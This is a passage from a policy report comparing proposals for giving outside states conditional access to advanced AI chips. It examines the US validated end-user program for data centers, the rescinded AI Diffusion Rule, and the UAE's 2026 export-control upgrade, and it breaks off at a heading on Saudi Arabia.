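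The declaration commits its members to cooperate on minerals, energy, semiconductors, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and to reduce their dependence on vulnerable suppliers. It does not limit what AI systems they may train or set a common rule for selling chips to other states. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers have called the group a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Members might do this, but they have not accepted any duty to do so.

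Belfield says a chip agreement would need the cooperation of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Three of these five were founding signatories of Pax Silica, so that group could become the core of a supplier agreement. Its members would first have to agree on limits for themselves, because otherwise they would be asking outside states to accept safeguards that they did not follow.

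### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What an outside state may get | Terms | Who decides | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Chips, once certified | Licensing of large models, developers and data centers; possibly the same trade bans | International AI Organization, then the exporting state | Sale under safeguards |
| Belfield | Large quantities of chips, once found compliant | The agency's safeguards; perhaps participation in the agency | International AI Agency | Sale under safeguards |
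| O'Keefe | Possible exceptions, mainly for models | Not specified | The members jointly | Benefits for members |
| Scher and colleagues | Rented computing; almost no purchases | Monitoring in a party's data center | Coalition Technical Body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | Near-total ban on sales |
| Pax Silica | Whatever each supplier allows | National export rules | Each supplier's government | Benefits for members |

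Belfield's plan contains the nearest equivalent of the ozone clause, if compliance is the only test. The certification plan has the same effect through a different mechanism, since it does not distinguish between a member and a state that meets the standards. *Chips for Peace* mostly offers membership on attractive terms. The MIRI draft also offers membership, but it puts much heavier pressure on states that refuse.

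In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the July 2026 version of the MIRI draft, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett still say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

### From application to delivery

In a hypothetical case, a state with no AI regulator wants 20,000 H100 chips for a new data center. The certification plan is in force, including its optional trade rules.

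The state begins by passing laws to license large models, AI developers and data centers. It has too few experts to supervise them, so it asks the International AI Organization to monitor its companies. Trager and colleagues propose this service for smaller states. The organization does the technical checks, but the state must punish any company that fails them. The state also bans AI trade with uncertified countries, which may mean giving up an existing supplier.

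The organization then assesses whether the state's laws meet its standards and whether the state can enforce them. A newcomer has no large data center yet, and therefore no record of supervising one, so the assessors would have to rely on its laws, its staff and its agreement to outside monitoring.

After certification, the state's buyer places the order, but the exporting government (BIS, for chips from the United States) can still refuse to license it. If the government approves, the chips arrive, and the operator must account for them and may not rent them to unlicensed developers. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, all 20,000 chips working together would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours, so the licensing rules would cover even short training runs.

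Under the MIRI draft, a state outside the agreement would have to join before it could expect to buy advanced AI chips. Its purchases would then have a presumption of approval, but it would have to give at least 14 days' notice of the transfer and install the chips in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. To withdraw later, it would have to give a year's notice and either surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

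That duty would address chips already delivered, which ending an ozone-style exemption would not do. Parties could include the same duty in the terms of a sale to an outside state, but enforcing it would be harder. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the NPT and continued its nuclear program despite sanctions.

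## What does the US validated end-user program ask of a foreign data center?

No international body certifies buyers of AI chips, but the United States has written rules for certifying foreign companies. A company that passes becomes a validated end user (VEU), and exporters can then ship listed goods to it without applying for a license each time. BIS created the program in 2007 for companies in China and India, and opened it to data centers on October 2, 2024. Approval carries no treaty duties, but the program sets out in more detail than any other US program what a supplier might require of a data center abroad.

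### Who can apply, and what they disclose

A data center can apply if exports of advanced AI chips to its country require a license and the country isn't in Group D:5, the arms-embargoed group. Either the operator or a company that wants to sell to it can file the request. Under the rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024), approval can cover nearly anything on the US control list that a data center needs, not only chips. It cannot cover certain military items, or goods that the United States controls for reasons of missile technology or crime control.

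The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748—Information Required in Requests for VEU Authorization* (2024) first requires the applicant to provide every version of the candidate company's name and describe its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures. The applicant must also disclose any business or corporate ties the company has to organizations on the US government's lists of restricted and sanctioned parties.

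The applicant must then list its current and potential customers, unless a law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. This is a lot for a cloud company to disclose. BIS wants the list because customers can use the chips remotely, so vetting only the operator would miss many of the people who use them.

Most of the remaining paperwork concerns security. The applicant describes how it guards each building, who may enter, and which employees can reach the machines over the network. It supplies a cybersecurity plan, a plan for logging and monitoring activity, rules for vetting staff, and a procedure for investigating and reporting incidents. It must also describe its network, name its service providers, and submit a separate plan for keeping prohibited vendors and technology out of its supply chain. A data center with equipment from a blacklisted Chinese supplier might therefore have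 to replace that equipment before applying.

The application also includes a technology control plan, which states how much computing power each use of the data center requires. If a company requested 50,000 chips for a customer service business that could plausibly use 5,000, the plan would give officials a reason to ask about the other 45,000 before any chips shipped.

BIS expected ten applications. In its official paperwork estimate, it used an existing figure of 29.4 minutes per submission, which must be far less than the time it takes to write a cybersecurity plan.

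### The host government and the review committee

To be certified, a company needs its national government to approach the US Commerce and State Departments and assure them that the technology will be safe and secure. Officials also look at the country's export controls and at whether it supports the international export control regimes, under which supplier states coordinate their lists of controlled goods. A well-run company could therefore fail because of where it is, and a government that wanted data centers would have a reason to improve its controls.

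The End-User Review Committee decides whether to approve an application. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* lists the committee's members as the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, with other agencies as appropriate. The committee considers the company's record of complying with US export controls, its ability to prevent misuse and diversion, its plans for future technology, and its relationships with US and foreign companies. It can ask to visit the site before it decides, and every applicant must agree to later visits by US officials.

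Supplement No. 9 to Part 748 of the export regulations sets out the committee's procedure. Commerce chairs the committee, which has 30 days to decide once a complete application has gone to all the member agencies. Time spent waiting for more information doesn't count toward the 30 days. Approval requires a unanimous vote, but a majority is enough to remove a company from the list. An agency that disagrees with the outcome can take the matter to a more senior committee, as with an ordinary license.

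These voting rules favor caution. Defense, for example, can block a data center that the other three departments want to approve, unless someone higher up overrules the objection. An AI agreement that copied the unanimity rule would give every party a veto over every buyer, which would be much less workable among rival states than among departments that answer to the same president.

A refusal has no formal consequences. It creates no new license requirement, and the company can still apply for ordinary licenses.

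### What an approved data center must do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends a successful applicant a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions, and adds the applicant's name to a public list, Supplement No. 7. Entries can be specific. The entry for Advanced Micro Devices in China, under the older program, names individual buildings in a Shanghai business park. Boeing's composites factory in Tianjin could receive certain machine tools only if they were accurate to no better than 13 microns. A company with several sites may be able to receive an item at only some of them, according to BIS's *Validated End User Program FAQs*.

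BIS tailors the conditions to the risk. Its examples for data centers include keeping out people who work for organizations or countries of concern, admitting US inspectors, and not supplying such organizations or countries with computing power above a set threshold. Before the first shipment, the exporter must get the data center's written certification that it will comply. The exporter also notifies the data center in writing of what it is shipping under the program.

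The data center must use the chips at its own approved site. It may move them to another of its approved sites in the same country, but it needs separate permission to send them abroad or to anyone else. Twice a year it reports to BIS. Under the October 2024 text, each report covered

- the current inventory of items received under the program,
- when they arrived and who took delivery,
- how the data center was using its computing power, and
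- its current customers, with a description of what each was using.

BIS can check these reports against the company's records, including on site. The company must also promptly tell BIS about any significant change to the facts in its application, such as a new owner.

Nearly all of these are security terms. The rule forbids using the chips for the activities in Part 744 of the regulations, which include work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The reports on computing use could also help an inspector look for a large training run. But none of BIS's example conditions limits the size of a training run or requires a company to test its models. BIS could tailor the conditions, so it could have written a training cap into an approval letter, but the program did not require one.

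Under one clause, the special conditions attached to an item end if the item stops needing a license for the data center's country, even if it has already been delivered. This makes sense for export control, because the government has decided that the country no longer needs watching so closely. It would cause trouble in an agreement to limit dangerous AI, because relaxing the rules for future sales would also release a buyer from its promises about the chips it already had.

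The rule covers withdrawal in one sentence, which allows the status to be revised, suspended or revoked, in whole or in part. The sentence specifies no grounds or notice period.

### The factories in China

BIS has used this power against companies in China several times. In December 2024 it removed three companies from the program on the same day that it put 140 organizations on its main blacklist (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). The 2025 withdrawals are more instructive because they affected companies from a close ally.

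Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large South Korean memory chip makers, run factories in China that depend on American equipment. The United States restricted exports of such equipment to China in October 2022. A year later, in the rule *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023), BIS revised the two companies' VEU authorizations so that they could keep receiving the equipment. The new terms took effect on October 17, 2023 and had no end date.

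They lasted a little over two years. In September 2025 BIS published the *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, which removed both companies' factories from the list effective December 31, along with a plant in Dalian that Intel had sold to SK Hynix. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost the same status for its factory in Nanjing. BIS called the arrangement a loophole that exempted a few foreign companies from the licenses their competitors needed, but it did not accuse any of them of breaking their terms. It said it intended to grant licenses for what the factories needed to keep running, but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology. At the end of the year it gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licenses for 2026.

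This was milder than it sounds, because the companies had about four months' notice and their factories stayed open. But after a change of administration, and through no fault of their own, their approval went from having no end date to needing renewal every year. Under the Montreal Protocol, a state could lose its exemption because its data were missing or its year had ended, and it knew both rules beforehand. A validated end user, by contrast, can keep every promise and still lose its status because the supplier has changed its policy.

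Governments will always want some freedom to withdraw access. But that freedom gives buyers less reason to accept intrusive terms, because a data center that costs billions of dollars needs years of dependable supply to pay for itself. An AI agreement could offer outside buyers more than Washington did by listing the grounds for withdrawal in advance and letting someone other than the supplier judge whether they apply.

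### Whether approval is worth the trouble

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that the program makes exports faster and more certain. Once a company is on the list, any exporter can ship it an approved item as soon as the order arrives. An older BIS guide, *Validated End-User Program*, adds that the buyer no longer has to wonder if the government will approve each application. This is valuable to a data center that adds chips every few months. Under ordinary licensing, the operator has to commit to a purchase before it knows if it can have the goods.

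The program also helps the government, which sees the whole site, including its customers and suppliers, instead of one shipment at a time. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when the program opened, said it would "rigorously vet applicants", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

The main objection is this same rigor. BIS acknowledged that the data-center program had more barriers to entry than the older one for factories, as Export Compliance Daily noted. The process can also be slow. The committee has a 30-day deadline, but the 30 days don't start until the application is complete, and the applicant's government has no deadline for giving its assurances. The delay alone might be bearable, because a company can keep buying under ordinary licenses while it waits.

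The intrusion is harder to avoid. A cloud company sells privacy as well as computing, and its customers may not want a foreign government to know who they are or what they are running. If those customers include the host country's ministries, the host government may object to American inspectors in the data center. An ordinary license can also carry reporting or inspection duties, but the buyer takes them on for one purchase and can decide each time whether the chips are worth those duties.

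So a company that wants one large shipment has little reason to apply. The program makes the most sense for a company that expects to buy often and already meets strict security standards. BIS itself forecast only ten applications.

All this assumes that ordinary licenses are available. VEU status would be worth much more if they became scarce, as they would have under the next rule.

### Universal and national approval

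In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license for advanced AI chips almost everywhere, with broad exceptions for the United States' 18 closest partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. For most other countries not under a US arms embargo, it set a national limit on chips. It also replaced the single data-center approval of October 2024 with two kinds.

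| | Universal VEU | National VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible companies | Those based in the United States or the 18 partner countries | Also those based in most other countries, but not in Group D:5 or Macau |
| What one approval covers | Data centers in any country outside Group D:5 and Macau | Data centers in one country |
| Limit | At most 25% of the company's AI computing power outside the partner group, and 7% in any one country there; a US company must keep at least 50% at home | A ceiling for each company in each country, rising to about 320,000 H100 chips over two years |

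*NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice to exporters about the government's shipment-reporting system, lists the eligible destinations and the codes exporters were to enter for each kind.

The universal limits were shares of the advanced chips a company owned, so they rose as it acquired more. An American company with a million chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 outside the partner group, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so using the full allowance would have meant spreading the chips over at least four. The limits were meant to keep most of the industry in the United States and allied countries, and to stop any one outside country from becoming a major center. They had little to do with whether the foreign sites were secure.

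The national limit for buyers without VEU status was a fixed quantity, 790 million TPP per country for the years 2025 to 2027. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The allocation in chips is therefore

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

The same allocation would be about 5,600 Rubin chips. Because the limit is written in TPP, faster chips don't raise the total computing power a country can buy, as they would under a limit on the number of chips. But the limit falls behind the frontier. The largest data center that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 had about 14 times as much computing power as this rule would have allowed a whole country to buy in three years without VEU status.

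Under the January rule, chips sold to validated end users did not count toward their country's allocation, and a company with national approval could have had more than six times as many chips as all the unapproved buyers in its country together. This gave companies a much stronger reason to accept the inspections. A company that disliked them could ask for a license instead under the October 2024 rule, but under the January rule it would have had to compete with other unapproved buyers in its country for a small fixed supply, and would likely have been refused once that supply ran out. The limit would not have affected very small buyers, because a company could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year outside it.

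The White House said that a government could also double its national allocation, to about 100,000 H100s, by signing an agreement with the United States that aligned its export controls, technology security and clean energy policies with American ones. This was the closest the rule came to offering an outside state chips in return for obligations that the state itself accepted. Those obligations would have served American security and energy policy, but would not have limited what the state's companies trained.

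The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* required every approved company to have a track record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards for large data centers, or a credible plan to meet them. A company without that record could therefore qualify on its plans, much as a state with no large data centers would have to under the international certification scheme.

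Yet the rule weakened the reporting requirements. The version in force in May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*, still requires an inventory and delivery dates twice a year, but only companies with national approval must list their customers. Companies no longer have to describe how the data center uses its computing power. A universal VEU, probably a large American or allied cloud company, would report what it had received and when. These reports may be enough to detect missing chips, but an inspector would learn nothing from them about training, which would matter most for an AI agreement.

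### What is left of the program

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies generally had until May 15 to comply, and the security standard for validated end users was not due to apply until January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that chip companies and American allies had protested against the rule.

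The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. In July 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still contained the data center guidelines that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said it would not apply. A foreign operator would have found a detailed application procedure there for a program that was effectively on hold. BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the rule "has never been enforced".

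The rescission removes the basis for the universal and national authorizations and their limits. It is less clear whether the original October 2024 program survives, since it came from a separate rule that the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten. BIS's summary of the November rule mentions rescinding only the AI Diffusion Rule, which would be consistent with going back to the earlier version. But *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, includes the whole data-center VEU framework among the provisions that BIS deleted, though another passage refers only to the program's caps. An operator would have to clarify this with BIS before spending money on an application.

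If the earlier version survived, it could be useful again, because the November rule added license requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Data centers in those countries that have no American parent would benefit most from advance approval.

No data center is publicly known to have won approval under either version. BIS must name every validated end user in Supplement No. 7, so that list would be the only conclusive evidence, and when the data-center program opened, every name on it belonged to the older program. A lack of approvals would be unsurprising, because the first version of the data-center program ran for only 15 weeks before BIS rewrote it, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the new version. Few companies would have opened their customer records to a foreign government for a status that might not exist by the time the committee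 voted. The United Arab Emirates, one of the most eager buyers, got its list of approved companies through a separate arrangement between governments.

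## What did the United Arab Emirates receive, and on what terms?

In July 2026, after more than two years of bargaining with Washington, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) got standing permission for a list of approved companies to receive advanced AI chips. Its access had first rested on a contract between two companies. A framework between the US and UAE governments followed in 2025, and then individual export licenses.

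### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

G42 is the UAE's leading AI company and has state backing. It had bought equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies, and American officials feared that US technology supplied to G42 would end up in China. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board.

The Biden administration supported the partnership, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, but it attached conditions. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* calls them stringent and notes that G42 had to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. News reports at the time said G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Microsoft and G42 made their security promises in a binding agreement worked out with both governments, but its text is not public, so outsiders can't tell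 exactly what G42 had to remove or who confirmed its removal.

G42 later built its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it presents as a way to meet US export rules. A buyer's own system can save the supplier a lot of work, but its value depends on the supplier's power to inspect it.

These duties applied to G42 rather than to the UAE as a whole. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still operating in the UAE in 2025, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The article also cites a source who had told Reuters that organized smugglers were moving AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE. Terms imposed on one company can make its data centers safer without restricting chip traders elsewhere in the country.

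### The May 2025 framework

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, just after his administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, and the US and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, the administration had not disclosed crucial details of the Gulf deals and may not have settled them.

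According to news reports, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get 100,000 of them each year, and American companies building data centers in the UAE would get the other 400,000. On those figures, the UAE could import about ten times as many chips in one year as the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed its unapproved buyers in three years, and the chips would be faster.

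The split between operators was a kind of security measure, because an American company that runs a data center abroad must still obey US export law, and its managers and most of its business are within reach of American courts. An AI agreement could use the same approach by letting companies from party states operate chips in an outside state while remaining bound by their treaty duties. The host would still control the land and the power supply, however, and could seize the building.

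The UAE's clearest published promise, announced by the White House, was to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. This makes it less likely that the UAE will overtake the United States, but it doesn't restrict who can use the Emirati chips or what those users can train. The promise's economic value is also hard to judge, because some of the American data centers might have found other investors anyway.

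The White House also said the UAE had committed to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones and to protect US technology against diversion. The published summary did not specify the measures the UAE would have to take.

The two leaders also unveiled plans for a campus of data centers in Abu Dhabi with a capacity of five gigawatts. G42 would build the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. At the same ratio of chips to power as in the largest data center that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026, the full campus would hold

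700,000 × 5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 3.2 million H100-equivalents.

This is about a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity in January 2026. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a finished campus would probably have more capacity.

### Licenses and construction

Companies still needed licenses to export chips under the framework, and these came slowly. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips into the UAE under the Biden administration, and that in September it had received licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the two amounts together equal about 26,000 H100s.

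On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 itself to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, in a decision that also covered the Saudi company Humain (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). The 35,000 chips were about a third of the 100,000 that G42 was reportedly due each year.

Construction has also gone more slowly than the announcements suggested. The campus was supposed to open its first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned total, in 2026. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found in August that only a first batch of chips had arrived and that slow licensing and the war with Iran had set the project back. They expect companies to hesitate to build in the region while the war continues. They also point out that G42 has less talent and capacity than the big American cloud companies.

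So G42 can now legally buy far more chips than it could install. The July 2026 rule's effects on security will depend on data centers that mostly do not exist yet, and a later administration would have time to change the terms before they are built.

### The change of Country Group

The rule took effect on July 10, 2026. It removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile concerns) and added it to A:5, the most favored group. The change made License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) available, a standing permission that covers goods including certain military items, satellites, and equipment for oil production and civil nuclear power.

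Most A:5 states qualified partly by joining the four multilateral export control regimes: the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes that the UAE belongs to none of them. The law firm says BIS made up for this by vetting particular recipients, whereas it trusts most other A:5 states as a whole.

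Buyers in the UAE had needed licenses for AI chips because the country was in Country Group D:4. If BIS had changed only the country lists, the UAE's move to A:5 would have let almost any Emirati company buy the chips without a license.

BIS therefore kept the license requirement for the UAE but made exceptions to it. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a shipment of advanced chips needs no license if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and all the end users are approved companies listed in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations. Morgan Lewis states the limit to approved companies in the headline of *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), and Squire Patton Boggs warns that an Emirati company not on the list gains nothing from the new status.

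### Who can buy without a license

| Recipient | Advanced chips | License Exception STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

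The approval for government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies or government contractors. Abu Dhabi's national oil company, for example, would have to apply separately. But the armed forces can buy AI chips without a license. This is a striking permission to give an outside state, because members of an agreement to limit dangerous AI would probably want to look at military buyers first.

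An exporter that sends chips to G42 for a data center that OpenAI will use needs no license, because both companies are on the list. If it sends the same chips to an unlisted Emirati bank, it has to apply for one. The bank could instead rent computing time from G42. Under the view of remote computing that BIS had long held, renting would probably not have made the bank an end user, so the list controls who may receive chips much more tightly than who may benefit from them.

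A company on the list can buy as many chips as it likes, so G42 could receive far more than the 100,000 a year in the reported split if it could pay for them and Nvidia could supply them. The list also does not name approved sites, and the address column for G42 and Core42 is marked as reserved. Under the older validated end-user program, BIS sometimes approved individual buildings.

G42 and Core42 have a deadline that the American companies do not. BIS explained in its introduction to the rule that the two must become US companies by April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, or apply again to keep their status. (Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives the date as April 10, but the published rule has April 6.) The legal text, however, does not mention their nationality. It makes both companies' approval expire automatically on that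 date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. G42 would therefore still need BIS to act even if it became a US company before the deadline, and BIS could extend the approval even if G42 had changed nothing.

The rule also doesn't define a US company, as Squire Patton Boggs points out. G42 could register a holding company in Delaware within days without changing its owners or moving its staff or chips. Moving its headquarters would be a bigger change, and selling a majority of its shares to Americans would be bigger still. Leber and colleagues cite reports that Emirati officials promised G42 would be "mostly owned by U.S. investors". Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported only that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors.

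American owners would give Washington more influence over G42's management. They would not by themselves secure a building or keep a customer from misusing the chips, and the UAE would still have jurisdiction over the site. A change of ownership is a rather weak substitute for security terms and makes more sense as an addition to them.

### How another company applies

Any other company in the UAE, including a local branch of an American one, can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. An advisory opinion is normally a written answer to a question about how the export rules apply, but here a favorable one leads to a place on the list. The company can ask to receive chips without a license, to use License Exception STA, or both.

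The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days from receiving the request to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS must then tell the company the decision within five days and, if the request is approved, start the process of adding the company to Supplement No. 8. The company should therefore know the result within 35 days, but the rule sets no deadline for the listing.

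The new procedure is easier than applying for validated end-user status as a data center. It gives the Departments of Defense and Energy no formal role, and it has no equivalent of that program's long list of required documents.

For License Exception STA, BIS will consider US national security and foreign policy interests case by case, including the applicant's ability to comply and its past record. BIS set out no separate test for chips, though it would presumably ask similar questions. An applicant can't tell from the rule how secure its data center has to be. This is convenient for officials, who can ask for more from a company that worries them. A company planning a large investment would probably prefer to know the standard in advance, even if it were strict.

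A company that is refused or does not want to wait can still apply for an ordinary license. BIS left MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, off the list but said it would look favorably on license applications involving MGX.

BIS expects the whole rule to eliminate about 50 license applications a year, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips. Each application also gave BIS a chance to set conditions, which it has largely lost for the approved recipients.

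### Security terms and rewards

BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives two main reasons for the upgrade: the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, and its support for US national security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran in 2026. The rule itself also cites over $1 trillion in Emirati investments in the United States and the UAE's position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East.

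BIS also gave security reasons. It described the UAE as a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods, and it keeps an export control officer in the country to work with the local authorities. But it published no assessment of the Emirati controls and no figures for diversion before or after the UAE adopted them.

| Element of the bargain | Purpose | How much is public |
|---|---|---|
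| G42 cuts ties with Chinese suppliers (2024) | Security | Reported; the agreement itself is not public |
| The UAE protects US technology against diversion (2025) | Security | A general promise, without the measures |
| Most imported chips go to American operators (2025) | Security and commerce | Reported; not a condition of the 2026 rule |
| The UAE matches its data centers with investment in the United States (2025) | Investment | Published in summary; reaffirmed in 2026 |
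| License-free chips go only to approved recipients (2026) | Security | Published in full |
| G42 and Core42 become US companies (2026) | Ownership and oversight | Published, but undefined; majority American ownership is only reported |
| Support against Iran | Military | Published as a reason for the upgrade |

None of the published terms is a safeguard. The closest is that the weapons restrictions in Part 744 of the export regulations still apply. Apart from those restrictions, G42 may train as large a model as its chips allow.

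The United States does not appear to have obtained new security assurances in 2026. Leber and colleagues found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. They add that the rule removed conditions the Commerce Department had attached to earlier shipments. BIS's announcement does not contradict them, since it refers to an existing commitment on diversion and a reaffirmed one on investment.

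There is a reasonable case for what BIS did. The UAE had given military help that mattered to Washington, and it could have invested elsewhere. MGX, for instance, has put more money into a Paris data center built around the French AI company Mistral. Leber and colleagues suggest that officials may also have hoped to strengthen American influence in the Gulf. The decision may turn out to be good foreign policy, but these benefits do not make a data center in Abu Dhabi any harder to misuse.

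The United States also gave up much of its leverage. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argued that only the United States could supply high-end chips at scale, so it could make continued access conditional on further commitments from the Gulf states. Ordinary licenses suit that approach because the buyer has to come back for each new shipment. After July 2026, the main fixed date on which Washington could ask for something was G42's April deadline, and the eight American companies and the Emirati government have no such deadline.

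Squire Patton Boggs stresses that the whole arrangement is administrative, so the United States can revise it quickly at any time. BIS put the rule into effect on the day it became public and was not required to ask for comments first. A future administration could withdraw the status in the same way, but the chips delivered by then would stay in the UAE.

### The November 2026 rule

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restored a limit on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers in the UAE through its remote-access rule. Leber and colleagues had warned in August that the July rule removed the earlier limits, because they were conditions of export licenses that no longer applied. The new requirement is in Part 744, which approval under Supplement No. 8 does not override, and BIS applies it to data centers "wherever located".

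If G42 wanted to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to Alibaba, the chips for that purpose would need a license even though G42 is on the approved list. Morrison Foerster explains that G42 could not avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites networked to operate as one. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived. A data center that was already providing this much computing power has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

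The rule about cloud customers is a fairly specific security term, but it does not restrict G42's own training or restore the other conditions in the earlier licenses. It also does little to address the concern that Leber and colleagues stressed in particular, that the United States would have less visibility and legal authority to protect model weights in the Gulf.

The November rule may also have accidentally opened a gap in the license requirement for unlisted Emirati buyers. In July, BIS had kept that requirement in two ways. For a less powerful class of advanced chips, it named the UAE in the regulation. For the most powerful chips, it kept enforcing a worldwide requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule that it was ignoring for most other countries. The November rule rescinded that worldwide requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS replaced it with the older requirement for Country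 Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

The UAE is no longer in any of those groups and is not one of the five countries. Unless the amended text provides for it separately, an unlisted Emirati company might need a license for weaker chips but not for the strongest ones. BIS very likely did not intend this, and an exporter would be wise to ask BIS before relying on it. An agreement that made exceptions for particular states would run the same risk of unintended results whenever its parties amended the general rule.

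### How close this comes to the ozone clause

The UAE resembles a compliant non-party to the four export control regimes. It has not joined any of them, but BIS found that the country runs effective controls of its own and gave it a status that normally goes to members. The parties to the Montreal Protocol treated compliant non-parties in much the same way.

The main difference is that the ozone parties made their findings jointly, from each applicant's figures, whereas one supplier alone decided the UAE's case. The members of the four regimes had no vote, and there was no common standard for the UAE to meet. If the ozone parties had worked this way, the United States could have exempted a friendly non-party from the CFC ban for sending troops to a war.

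That also means another state can't qualify by copying the UAE's conduct. A state that matched every Emirati export control would still lack the UAE's defense partnership, its $1 trillion of investment in the United States and its part in the campaign against Iran. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, all four states that met the test in 2005 received the same exemption. Leber and colleagues expect Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for treatment similar to the UAE's, and Squire Patton Boggs thinks the model may recur. But BIS has not indicated whether it will extend the model to other states, so they have to negotiate without knowing what they would need to offer.

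The duties also differ. A state exempted under the ozone clause kept the same limits as the parties, but neither the UAE nor the United States accepted any limit on AI training. The UAE therefore had no shared restraint to free-ride on, so its case can't show whether conditional access would weaken an AI agreement. It does suggest that a supplier may quickly relax its terms when it wants something else from the buyer.

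The temporary ozone exemptions mostly covered states until they ratified. G42 and Core42's approval is also temporary, but it is meant to lead to American ownership. The parties to an AI agreement could use temporary approval for a different purpose. They might, for instance, approve an outside state's data centers for 270 days while it passed the laws that the agreement required. They would need to define the goal more precisely than BIS did, because otherwise neither side could tell on the last day whether the state had met it.

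## How do the terms for Saudi Arabia and China compare?

Neither Saudi Arabia nor China has a list of approved buyers like the one the UAE got in July 2026, so companies still need a license to send advanced AI chips to either country. Washington has authorized a Saudi company to buy some of Nvidia's most powerful chips but has not published the conditions. China can get only older chips, under a published rule.

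### Humain and the Saudi deals

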